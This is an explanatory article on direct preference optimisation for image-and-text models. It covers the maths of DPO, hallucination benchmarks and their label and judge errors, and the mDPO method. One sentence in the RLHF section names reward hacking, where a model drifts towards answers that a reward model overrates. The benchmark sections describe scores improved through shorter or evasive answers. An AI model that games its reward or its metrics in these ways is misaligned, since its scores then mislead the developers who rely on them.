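# Direct preference optimisation for multimodal models: can it reduce hallucination and bias without a separate reward model?

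## What is direct preference optimisation, and how does it do without a reward model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proposed the method for text in *Direct Preference Optimization*, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

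Researchers soon applied preference training to models that take images as well as text. According to *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they first used it to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things that the image does not show.

### The parts of a multimodal model

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input. Most have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into vectors of numbers. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole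 arrangement into one formula, which in the notation used below is

$$p(y\mid m,x)=f\big(y\mid [\,P(E(m))\,;\,\mathrm{emb}(x)\,]\big)$$

Here $m$ is the image, $x$ is the question text and $y$ is the answer. $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the projector, $f$ is the language model and $\mathrm{emb}$ is its table of word vectors. The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and much-copied version of this design. LLaVA connects an existing encoder, CLIP, to an existing language model, Vicuna, through a single matrix. The researchers first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. The second step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate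 example answers. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written those answers from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images.

The plan has changed little since. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, a two-layer projector that merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one token, and a language model. Training again starts with the projector alone. One exception is the 12-billion-parameter model in the Gemma 4 family. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it has no vision encoder and uses only a matrix of 35 million parameters to feed raw patches to the language model. The family's 31-billion-parameter model keeps a vision encoder of 550 million parameters.

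These sizes show that the visual part is much smaller than the language part, and a model can answer many questions with the language part alone. Lee and colleagues attached an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion, and tested it on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions about images. It answered 56.8% correctly with the images and 42.3% without them, while random guessing would have scored 12.2%. A model's language prior is what it would answer from the text alone. The prior is often useful because a question and its answer options can contain strong clues to the answer. On art questions from a related test, the same model did slightly better without the pictures (63.3% against 56.7%). On accounting questions, where the picture holds figures missing from the text, the image raised its score from 36.7% to 56.7%.

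### Hallucination and two kinds of bias

A hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image does not support. One of Liu and colleagues' training images shows people loading luggage into a black car in an underground car park. If a model correctly described this scene but added a dog on the back seat, the dog would be a hallucination. Yu and colleagues report that, in one set of 1,400 answers that people corrected by hand, 41.2% of the hallucinations concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10% attributes such as colour, and 5.3% actions.

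The word "bias" has two meanings in this literature. Language-prior bias, which some papers call modality bias, means relying on the language prior when the answer should come from the image. A model with this bias answers "yellow" when shown a green banana and asked for its colour, because bananas in text are mostly yellow. This bias is harder to identify in measurements than in examples. Lee and colleagues tested a system built on the language model Qwen3-32B on a task about comparing how much light two surfaces reflect. It scored 41.0% with the image, about the level of its language prior. They interpret this as the prior overriding visual information that had reached the model, but a model whose encoder passed on nothing useful about reflectance would score much the same.

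Social bias means answers that stereotype the people shown or differ by their gender, race or other group. For example, a model might call a man in hospital scrubs a doctor and a woman in the same scrubs a nurse. The guess may well come from the language prior, as with the banana, so the two kinds of bias can share a cause. They still need different tests. The answer about the banana can be checked against the picture, but the picture doesn't show whether the woman is a nurse, so a test for social bias has to check whether the model treats the two people differently.

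Supervised fine-tuning is poorly suited to removing such errors. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) that it weights every token of the example answer equally. The model receives no examples of what to avoid, and an answer with an invented dog shares nearly all its tokens with a correct one. A preference pair can include both answers and mark the one with the dog as worse.

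### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) set out the version of RLHF that became standard. The paper applied it to GPT-3, a text model, but the procedure also allows prompts with images, so the formulas below include the image $m$.

The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers wrote example answers, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.

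Next comes the reward model. For each of some 33,000 further prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers, and every ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers make 36). To turn pairs into scores, Ouyang and colleagues used what is known as the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that one item beats another. If $r(m,x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, then the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

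$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid m,x)=\sigma\big(r(m,x,y_w)-r(m,x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. A probability is the right thing to predict here, because people disagree: Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward model itself is a copy of the fine-tuned language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of a prediction of the next token. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

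$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\log\sigma\big(r(m,x,y_w)-r(m,x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen and $y_l$ the rejected answer. Only the difference between the scores enters. Add 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt, and neither the predictions nor the loss will change. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this loose constant by shifting the scores until the labellers' own answers averaged zero. For RLHF that is a piece of housekeeping, but DPO would not work without the loose constant.

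In the last stage the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its scores rise. With $\pi(y\mid m,x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(m,x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. The distance between the two models is measured by the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is than under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that distance. Without the penalty, the language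 model can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking.

Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Besides the reward model, PPO needs a value network, which estimates the expected score from an unfinished answer so that training can credit or blame particular tokens. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once (the one in training, the reference, the reward model and the value network), and the model in training has to generate new answers at every step.

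### Deriving DPO from the same objective

Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective just given and asked which model would maximise it exactly. The KL penalty is an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(m,x,y)\right]$$

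The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the denominator and makes it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)\,e^{r(m,x,y)/\beta}$. Taken over all possible answers, these products do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum makes them so. That sum is the partition function,

$$Z(m,x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)\,e^{\,r(m,x,y)/\beta}$$

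and the distribution that results is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid m,x)=\frac{1}{Z(m,x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)\,e^{\,r(m,x,y)/\beta}$$

With these definitions, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})-\log Z(m,x)$. $Z$ depends on the image, the question, the reference model and the reward, but not on $\pi$, so only the KL divergence matters for the minimisation. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^{*}$, which we have in closed form.

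In words, the best model's probabilities are the reference model's, shifted towards answers with higher rewards. Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each 50%, and their rewards are 0.1 and 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the first answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{1}\approx2.72$, while the other's is unchanged. $Z$ is then 1.86, and the new probabilities are 73% and 27%. Halving $\beta$ weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%.

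For a real model nobody can carry out this sum. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{541}$ different answers of 100 tokens each. The closed form seems useless for that reason. Rafailov and colleagues' way round it was to read the equation backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(m,x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)}+\beta\log Z(m,x)$$

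Any reward function can thus be written in terms of the model that is best for it. The term with $Z$ is still there, but it contains no $y$. For a given image and question it adds the same constant to the reward of every answer, and a constant of that kind makes no difference to the Bradley-Terry model. Subtract the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one, and $\beta\log Z(m,x)$ drops out:

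$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid m,x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_l\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid m,x)}\right)$$

The cancellation needs both answers to belong to the same image and the same question; a pair that contrasts two images has two different $Z$s. Where it holds, the probability of a human choice depends only on quantities that a computer can work out. It remains to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^{*}$ and to fit it to the observed choices, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

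$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid m,x)}\right)$$

again averaged over all pairs. This is the DPO loss, and in this form, with the image simply added to the prompt, Yu and colleagues find it in more than a dozen multimodal methods. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ has taken the place of the reward model's score and goes by the name of implicit reward. Hence the subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

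### A worked example

Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ by default. Before the first training step, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin between the implicit rewards are zero. The loss is therefore $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$ for every pair.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The model's implied probability that a person prefers the chosen answer has risen from 50% to $\sigma(0.5)=62\%$, and the loss has fallen to $-\log 0.622=0.474$.

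The factor of 7.4 applies to the whole answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a log-ratio of +2 over 100 tokens requires each token to become only about 2% more likely on average. The change need not be spread evenly. If the two answers differ only in whether a dog sits on the back seat, the words before the dog is mentioned are the same in both, so they contribute equally to both log-ratios and cancel.

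The derivative of the loss shows how hard each pair pulls on the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,x)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin. Each step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, with a strength of 0.05 at the start of the example and 0.038 at a margin of 0.5. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect, and pairs that it ranks wrongly have the most.

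The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.474. The chosen answer's probability would then have fallen to roughly a third of its value before training, but the loss would not reflect the drop. Such drops happen in practice, and some multimodal variants of DPO add a term to keep the chosen answer's probability up.

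### What the method saves, and what it still needs

DPO needs no reward network or value network, and the model doesn't generate answers during training. Instead, training uses pairs of existing answers and calculates how probable each answer is under the model being trained and under a reference model. Since the reference model never changes, developers can calculate its probabilities in advance. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that DPO keeps two models in memory, while conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback keeps four. They also describe DPO training as more stable and easier to tune.

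DPO still needs a reference model in some form, because its implicit reward is defined relative to that model. It also needs someone or something to decide which answer in each pair is better, because it only changes how preferences are used after they are collected.

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF aim at the same best model if human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the data and network are sufficient to find that model. With a limited set of pairs, however, the two methods can produce different models. In RLHF, the reward model constantly scores new answers that no labeller has seen, while DPO learns only from the pairs it has. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model applies preferences better to unfamiliar prompts and reduces the effect of wrong labels, while DPO tends to fit its pairs too closely, including the errors. Some developers therefore run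 DPO in rounds, sampling new answers from the latest model and having them labelled before each round, which brings back some of the work that DPO was designed to avoid.

### Three senses of "without a reward model"

In the modest sense, "without a reward model" means that no reward model runs in the training loop. The DPO loss meets this standard because it requires only a preference pair and two models. A reward model may still have been involved earlier. In one of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward model to select which of two texts was the chosen one. Some methods with DPO in their name do not meet even this standard. For example, Yu and colleagues describe MM-DPO, which uses a reward model during training to give some pairs more weight than others.

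In a stricter sense, "without a reward model" means that nobody trained one at any point. DPO on pairs labelled by people meets this standard. Pairs labelled by a large general model are a borderline case. Silkie, another method in Yu and colleagues' survey, used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to rate the answers of 12 models. Its developers trained no scorer of their own, but GPT-4V served as one, and GPT-4 had itself gone through RLHF. LLaVA-Critic does not meet the standard, because its developers first fine-tuned a model to score answers, which is a reward model under another name, and then ran DPO on the scores.

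In the strictest sense, "without a reward model" means without any outside judge, whether a person, a stronger model or a scorer. The survey includes two methods that meet this standard. In SIMA, the model being trained evaluates its own answers. In Image DPO, the researchers blur or pixelate the image and leave the text unchanged, so the label follows from how they made the pair. These labels cost almost nothing, but using them means assuming that the model can recognise its own mistakes, in SIMA, or that the answer fits the damaged image less well, in Image DPO.

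Reinforcement learning can also work without a reward model if a program can check the answers. Lee and colleagues trained their projector partly on competition mathematics problems that they had turned into images, and half of the reward depended on reaching the known solution. They used another language model to decide whether two ways of writing a solution were equivalent. A free description of a photograph has no known solution to check against, and much of the hallucination occurs in descriptions, so preferences between descriptions have to come from a judge or from the way the pairs are made.

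## How is hallucination measured, and how reliable are the scores?

Hallucinations in a free description are hard to count because there is no single correct description to compare it with. Benchmark designers get around this by asking about individual objects that annotators have already looked for, comparing the objects in a description with a list of what the image contains, or having a judge assess the answer. Five measures recur in research on preference training for images.

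| Measure | Task for the model | Scorer | Main numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Say whether a given object is in the image | Program, using existing labels | F1 or accuracy; higher is better |
| CHAIR | Describe the image | Program, using existing labels | Share of named objects that are absent; share of captions with such an object |
| Object HalBench | Describe the image in detail | Language model lists the objects named; program checks them against labels | The same two shares |
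| MMHal-Bench | Answer 96 open questions | GPT-4, without the image | Rating from 0 to 6; share of answers with a hallucination |
| AMBER | Describe the image; answer yes/no questions | Program, using labels made for the purpose | CHAIR; share of answers with a hallucination; coverage |

### Yes-or-no questions about objects

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) dates from 2023. The usual version, as described in *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), uses 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection whose annotators looked for 80 kinds of object in every picture. For each photograph, the model answers six questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE has three variants, which differ only in the absent objects. The random variant uses randomly chosen objects, the popular variant uses the most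 frequent objects in the collection, and the adversarial variant uses objects that often appear with those in the picture. Models score lowest on the adversarial questions, where the language prior favours a "yes". For example, a photograph of a fork makes a knife seem likely.

The main score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of present objects that the model confirms:

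$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On POPE, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) reports an F1 of 66.4% for an early LLaVA model that answered "yes" to 99.2% of the questions. The paper also notes that POPE results sometimes disagree with a model's descriptions. For example, a model may say there is no dog when asked, but still include one in its description of the image.

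### Counting invented objects in descriptions

CHAIR (Captioning Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) dates from 2018 and has two forms:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}},\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions that name an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The earlier photograph of the underground car park might be labelled with five objects: person, car, suitcase, backpack and handbag. A model writes: "Two people load a suitcase into a black car while a dog waits on the back seat." The caption names four objects (person, suitcase, car and dog), and the dog is not in the labels. $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is therefore 1/4, or 25%, and the caption counts as one hallucinating caption in $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$. Neither number would change if the car were white, because CHAIR checks only objects.

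*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which produced the 1,400 hand-corrected answers, uses a version of CHAIR called Object HalBench. It has 300 COCO images and eight differently worded requests for a detailed description. ChatGPT lists the objects in each answer, which the researchers found more accurate than matching words. The response-level rate corresponds to $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ and the mention-level rate to $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$.

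Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, made new labels for 1,004 images, covering 337 kinds of object instead of COCO's 80. They chose images without public labels, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. Besides CHAIR and the share of answers with a hallucination, which they call Hal, they report coverage:

$$\mathrm{Cover}=\frac{\text{present objects named}}{\text{all objects present}}$$

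The car park caption names three of five objects, so its coverage is 60%. Another score, Cog, is the share of named objects that are on a list of absent things a model is likely to hallucinate in that scene. AMBER also has about 14,000 yes/no questions on objects, attributes and whether two objects touch. It doesn't use a language model for scoring, so it is cheap and repeatable, but its word-matching program makes mistakes. It can count the colour orange as a fruit, or the "water" in "water bottle" as an invented object.

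### A judge for open questions

Sun and colleagues introduced MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions covering eight question types and twelve kinds of subject. For example, one question is about where a yellow boat is in relation to a white yacht. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6. The version of GPT-4 available to the researchers accepted only text, so it received a human-written reference answer and the names of some objects in the image instead of the image itself.

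Answers with a hallucination score 0 to 2, and answers without one score 3 to 6. An uninformative answer with no hallucination therefore scores higher than a very informative answer with one. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well, and they recommend also testing general helpfulness.

The researchers picked questions on which the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated. This favours every other model, because one that hallucinates just as often, but on different questions, will score better. The original LLaVA's hallucination rate on these questions was 84% rather than 100%, so either its answers varied between runs or the judge missed some of the errors.

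### Wrong labels

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple (2024) audited several of these benchmarks while comparing training methods. Most of their models scored between 86% and 88% on POPE, even when the models improved on other tests. The researchers reviewed 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong and found that about 20% of the labels were wrong or open to dispute, for example over whether a truck counts as a car. For a model scoring 87%, a fifth of the errors is 2.6 points, so correcting those labels would raise its score to just under 90%.

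Neuhaus and Hein relabelled all 500 images, with two people agreeing on each label. Among the questions whose official answer is "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% for "no". Some pictures labelled as containing a motorcycle showed a scooter, and in others the original annotators had missed a person behind glass.

Most of POPE's wrong labels are "yes" where the answer should be "no", so the benchmark penalises cautious models. On the corrected set, which Neuhaus and Hein call RePOPE, InternVL2.5-26B, which had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, fell from first to tenth among 17 models. The larger InternVL2.5-78B, which had answered "yes" to 44%, rose from twelfth to second.

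Preference training can also make a model more cautious. Sun and colleagues' RLHF lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's share of "yes" answers from 47.1% to 41.8% and its F1 from 82.7% to 81.5%. We can't tell from the original labels how much of the small drop in F1 was a real loss in performance.

As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of the errors counted against them. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image and inspects others more closely. According to the POPE labels, 234 of the quick answers were wrong. Under the RePOPE labels, 137 of those were right and 41 concerned ambiguous questions, which leaves 56 real errors, about a quarter. The share of real errors is probably higher among POPE errors in general, because the system presumably answers quickly when a question looks easy.

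### A judge that cannot see the image

On MMHal-Bench, Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with GPT-4's score in 21 of 96 cases. In one, the reference answer was that the picture showed four people. The model correctly answered that there were four: a man, a woman and two children. GPT-4 could not check the added detail, called it a hallucination and gave the answer 1 point. In another, the model invented a side view of a backpack, but GPT-4 found no fault and gave the answer 4 points.

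Sun and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases, but they counted only whether an answer contained a hallucination, and the answers came from two 2023 models. A judge that isn't given the image may well become less reliable as models improve, because better models add more correct details that the reference answer lacks.

In the RLHF-V experiments, Yu and colleagues also found GPT-4 unreliable on this benchmark, and they had people check for hallucinations instead. These raters found hallucinations in 65.6% of the answers from Sun and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter RLHF model, compared with 57% in the earlier GPT-4 evaluation.

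To fix this, Amirloo and colleagues propose showing the judge the image. Their version, MMHALBench-V, keeps the questions, reference answers and grading instructions but sends them with the image to GPT-4o, a later model that accepts pictures. They found its scores closer to human judgement.

The choice of judge can reverse a result. In one experiment, a model's score fell after training from 2.95 to 2.88 with a text-only judge but rose from 2.75 to 2.94 with a judge that saw the image. Both changes are small for a test of this size. The two judges were also different models, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the image. A judge that sees images can also hallucinate.

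### Shorter answers and lower rates

Amirloo and colleagues found CHAIR and Object HalBench noisy as well. Both missed some invented objects, so a better score could reflect which errors the benchmark detects rather than fewer errors overall. They also objected that researchers often report CHAIR without recall, the share of the objects in an image that the description mentions. AMBER's coverage score measures this share.

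Recall matters because a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less. If the car park caption had been "Two people stand beside a car", it would have named two objects, both present, and its CHAIR score would be zero. The model could produce this caption without recognising objects any better, just by stopping before it mentioned the dog. Coverage would drop from 60% to 40%, but a reader who saw only the CHAIR score would think the shorter caption was simply better.

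The effect is strongest for the share of answers with any hallucination. Suppose that each object a model names has a 5% chance of being absent, independently of the others. A description of ten objects then has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and a description of four has a 19% chance. Naming fewer objects roughly halves the rate without making the model more accurate about any single object.

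*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a method called VTI cut $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ from 53% to 36% while captions became 18% shorter, but $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ did not improve.

$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ also often falls when answers are shorter, because errors tend to come late. In the AMBER experiments, Wang and colleagues found most invented objects in the middle and later parts of answers. When they cut the answers off at different points, both hallucination and coverage rose with length.

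A comparison of two 2023 models shows that which one seems more reliable depends on the metric. GPT-4V hallucinated in more of its descriptions than Qwen-VL (30.7% against 23.6%), but a smaller share of the objects it named were absent from the images (4.6% against 5.5%). GPT-4V also covered more of the objects in the images (67.1% against 49.4%).

Newer methods still lower their hallucination scores while describing less of the content. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports a lower CHAIR, but the average caption shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. In *EVA-Cap* (2026), adding a reward for precision shortened video descriptions from 748 to 625 tokens and lowered the hallucination rate from 17.7 to 16.2. But the rate of missed content rose from 19.0 to 20.9, and hallucinations per 1,000 tokens rose from 8.1 to 8.9.

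Some researchers now correct for length. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) compares only the first 64 tokens of each caption, and *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts invented objects per 100 tokens. The improvement remained after the correction in both papers.

Gains from preference training can also hold up when answer length is taken into account. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a trained LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum answer length than the untrained model did at 40%, with comparable coverage, so length does not explain every gain. Answers of equal length can still differ in content, since a model can fill 64 tokens with remarks about the mood of a picture. Even a length-corrected hallucination rate should therefore be reported with recall or coverage.

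### The precision of a score from 96 questions

Even with perfect labels and a perfect judge, a rate from 96 questions would be imprecise. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance from the rate that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{96}}\approx0.05$$

for a measured rate $p$ of 0.55. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors to each side, from 0.45 to 0.65.

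Sun and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.55 (53 of 96 answers) before RLHF and 0.57 (55 of 96) after it. If each version had answered its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.07, and the gap would have to be about 0.14 to be distinguishable from chance. The average rating improved from 2.43 to 2.53, even though the hallucination rate got slightly worse.

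Testing both models on the same questions usually gives a more precise comparison, because some questions are hard for every model and some are easy for all. These cancel, and only the questions on which the models differ count. If $b$ is the share of questions on which only the first model hallucinates and $c$ the share on which only the second does, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

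If the errors of the two versions were unrelated, they would differ on about 47 of the 96 questions, and the formula would again give 0.07. If they differed on only 14, with six hallucinations found only before RLHF and eight only after, the standard error would be 0.04, and a gap of about 0.08 would be enough. This calculation requires the verdict on every question, not just the two overall rates.

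POPE has 3,000 questions in each variant, so its sampling error is much smaller, at about 0.6 points for an accuracy of 88%, and probably somewhat more because six questions share each image. Adding questions does not correct wrong labels or remove effects that shift all the answers together, such as the wording of the prompts. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024) checks for such problems by giving the same models a parallel version of the benchmark and testing whether the scores agree, a method borrowed from psychological testing.

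### Which benchmarks researchers still use

All five measures were still in use in 2026. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (February 2026) uses POPE and CHAIR. *DreamRealm* (November 2026) uses AMBER, MMHal-Bench and Object HalBench. Its judge is a newer model, Qwen3.8-flash, but it still receives only text, which was the main objection to the original MMHal-Bench judge.

*DreamRealm* also uses HallusionBench, which *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes as about 1,129 yes/no questions on 346 images. Some of the images are edited, and some questions come in contradictory pairs. A model that answers from its language prior tends to give the same answer even when the correct answer has changed.

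RePOPE corrected POPE's labels but did not make the test harder. Many models correctly classify more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects, so Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, a similar benchmark whose absent objects are harder to recognise as absent.

Some newer benchmarks include their own audits. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests for hallucinations induced by a question's premise, checked a sample of 200 items by hand. The human checkers agreed with the automatic judge on 95.5% of the answers. The labels they checked were valid 99.1% of the time for absent objects and 95.3% for present ones, so a false "yes" was again the more common error, though at about half the rate in POPE.

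## Does the training make the model use the image?

Every preference pair for a multimodal model comes with an image, but the DPO loss doesn't measure whether the model uses it. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a multimodal model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from the Silkie data, once with the images and once with only the text. On MMHal-Bench, the version trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

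Both versions could see the images during the test, so the result only shows that the images in the training pairs added nothing measurable on this benchmark. Ordinary DPO had also achieved little here. It raised Bunny's rating from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, which could be chance with only 96 questions. The experiment would be more convincing if it started from a training run that had clearly worked.

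### Why the loss allows it

The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen answer's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's, however this comes about. Suppose that training changes the model in a way that depends only on the words. Then for every image

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)}=g(x,y)$$

and the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)]\big)$, which does not contain $m$. If some feature of the text separates chosen from rejected answers throughout the data, training can push this loss towards zero without the images.

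Silkie's answers, for example, came from 12 models, so if GPT-4V usually preferred one model's answers, that model's style would predict the label. The hallucinations can also predict the label. In the car park example, the rejected answer mentions a dog on the back seat. A model could learn to check the back seat, or it could learn that descriptions of car parks shouldn't mention dogs. Either lesson would lower the loss. The second would even reduce hallucinations on most photographs of car parks, because most contain no dogs, but it fails when a dog is present.

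This shortcut depends on the data as well as the loss. If the data also included a photograph with a dog on the back seat, and the chosen answer for that photograph mentioned the dog, the word "dog" would no longer predict which answer was chosen. The model would need the image to tell the two cases apart.

### A preference between two images

Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds an image preference term. This term keeps the chosen answer fixed and compares the original image $m_w$ with a damaged copy $m_l$:

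$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

A change that depends only on the words no longer lowers the loss. Both log-ratios would equal $g(x,y_w)$, so their difference would be zero and the loss would stay at 0.693. The loss falls only if the answer's likelihood relative to the reference model is higher with the original image than with the damaged one.

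The damaged copy is a random crop. Wang and colleagues describe it as "cropping 0-20%" of the original, which could mean keeping up to a fifth of the image or removing up to a fifth. They also write that the crop contains insufficient visual information, which suggests that it keeps a fifth or less.

### The anchor

mDPO's other added term addresses the falling probability of chosen answers. The DPO loss does not prevent such a fall: in the earlier worked example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave the same loss, 0.474, as −1 and −6. Wang and colleagues often saw the chosen answer's probability fall during multimodal DPO. Since chosen answers are usually good ones, this can make the model worse.

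The anchor is a loss on the chosen answer alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,x)}-\delta\right)$$

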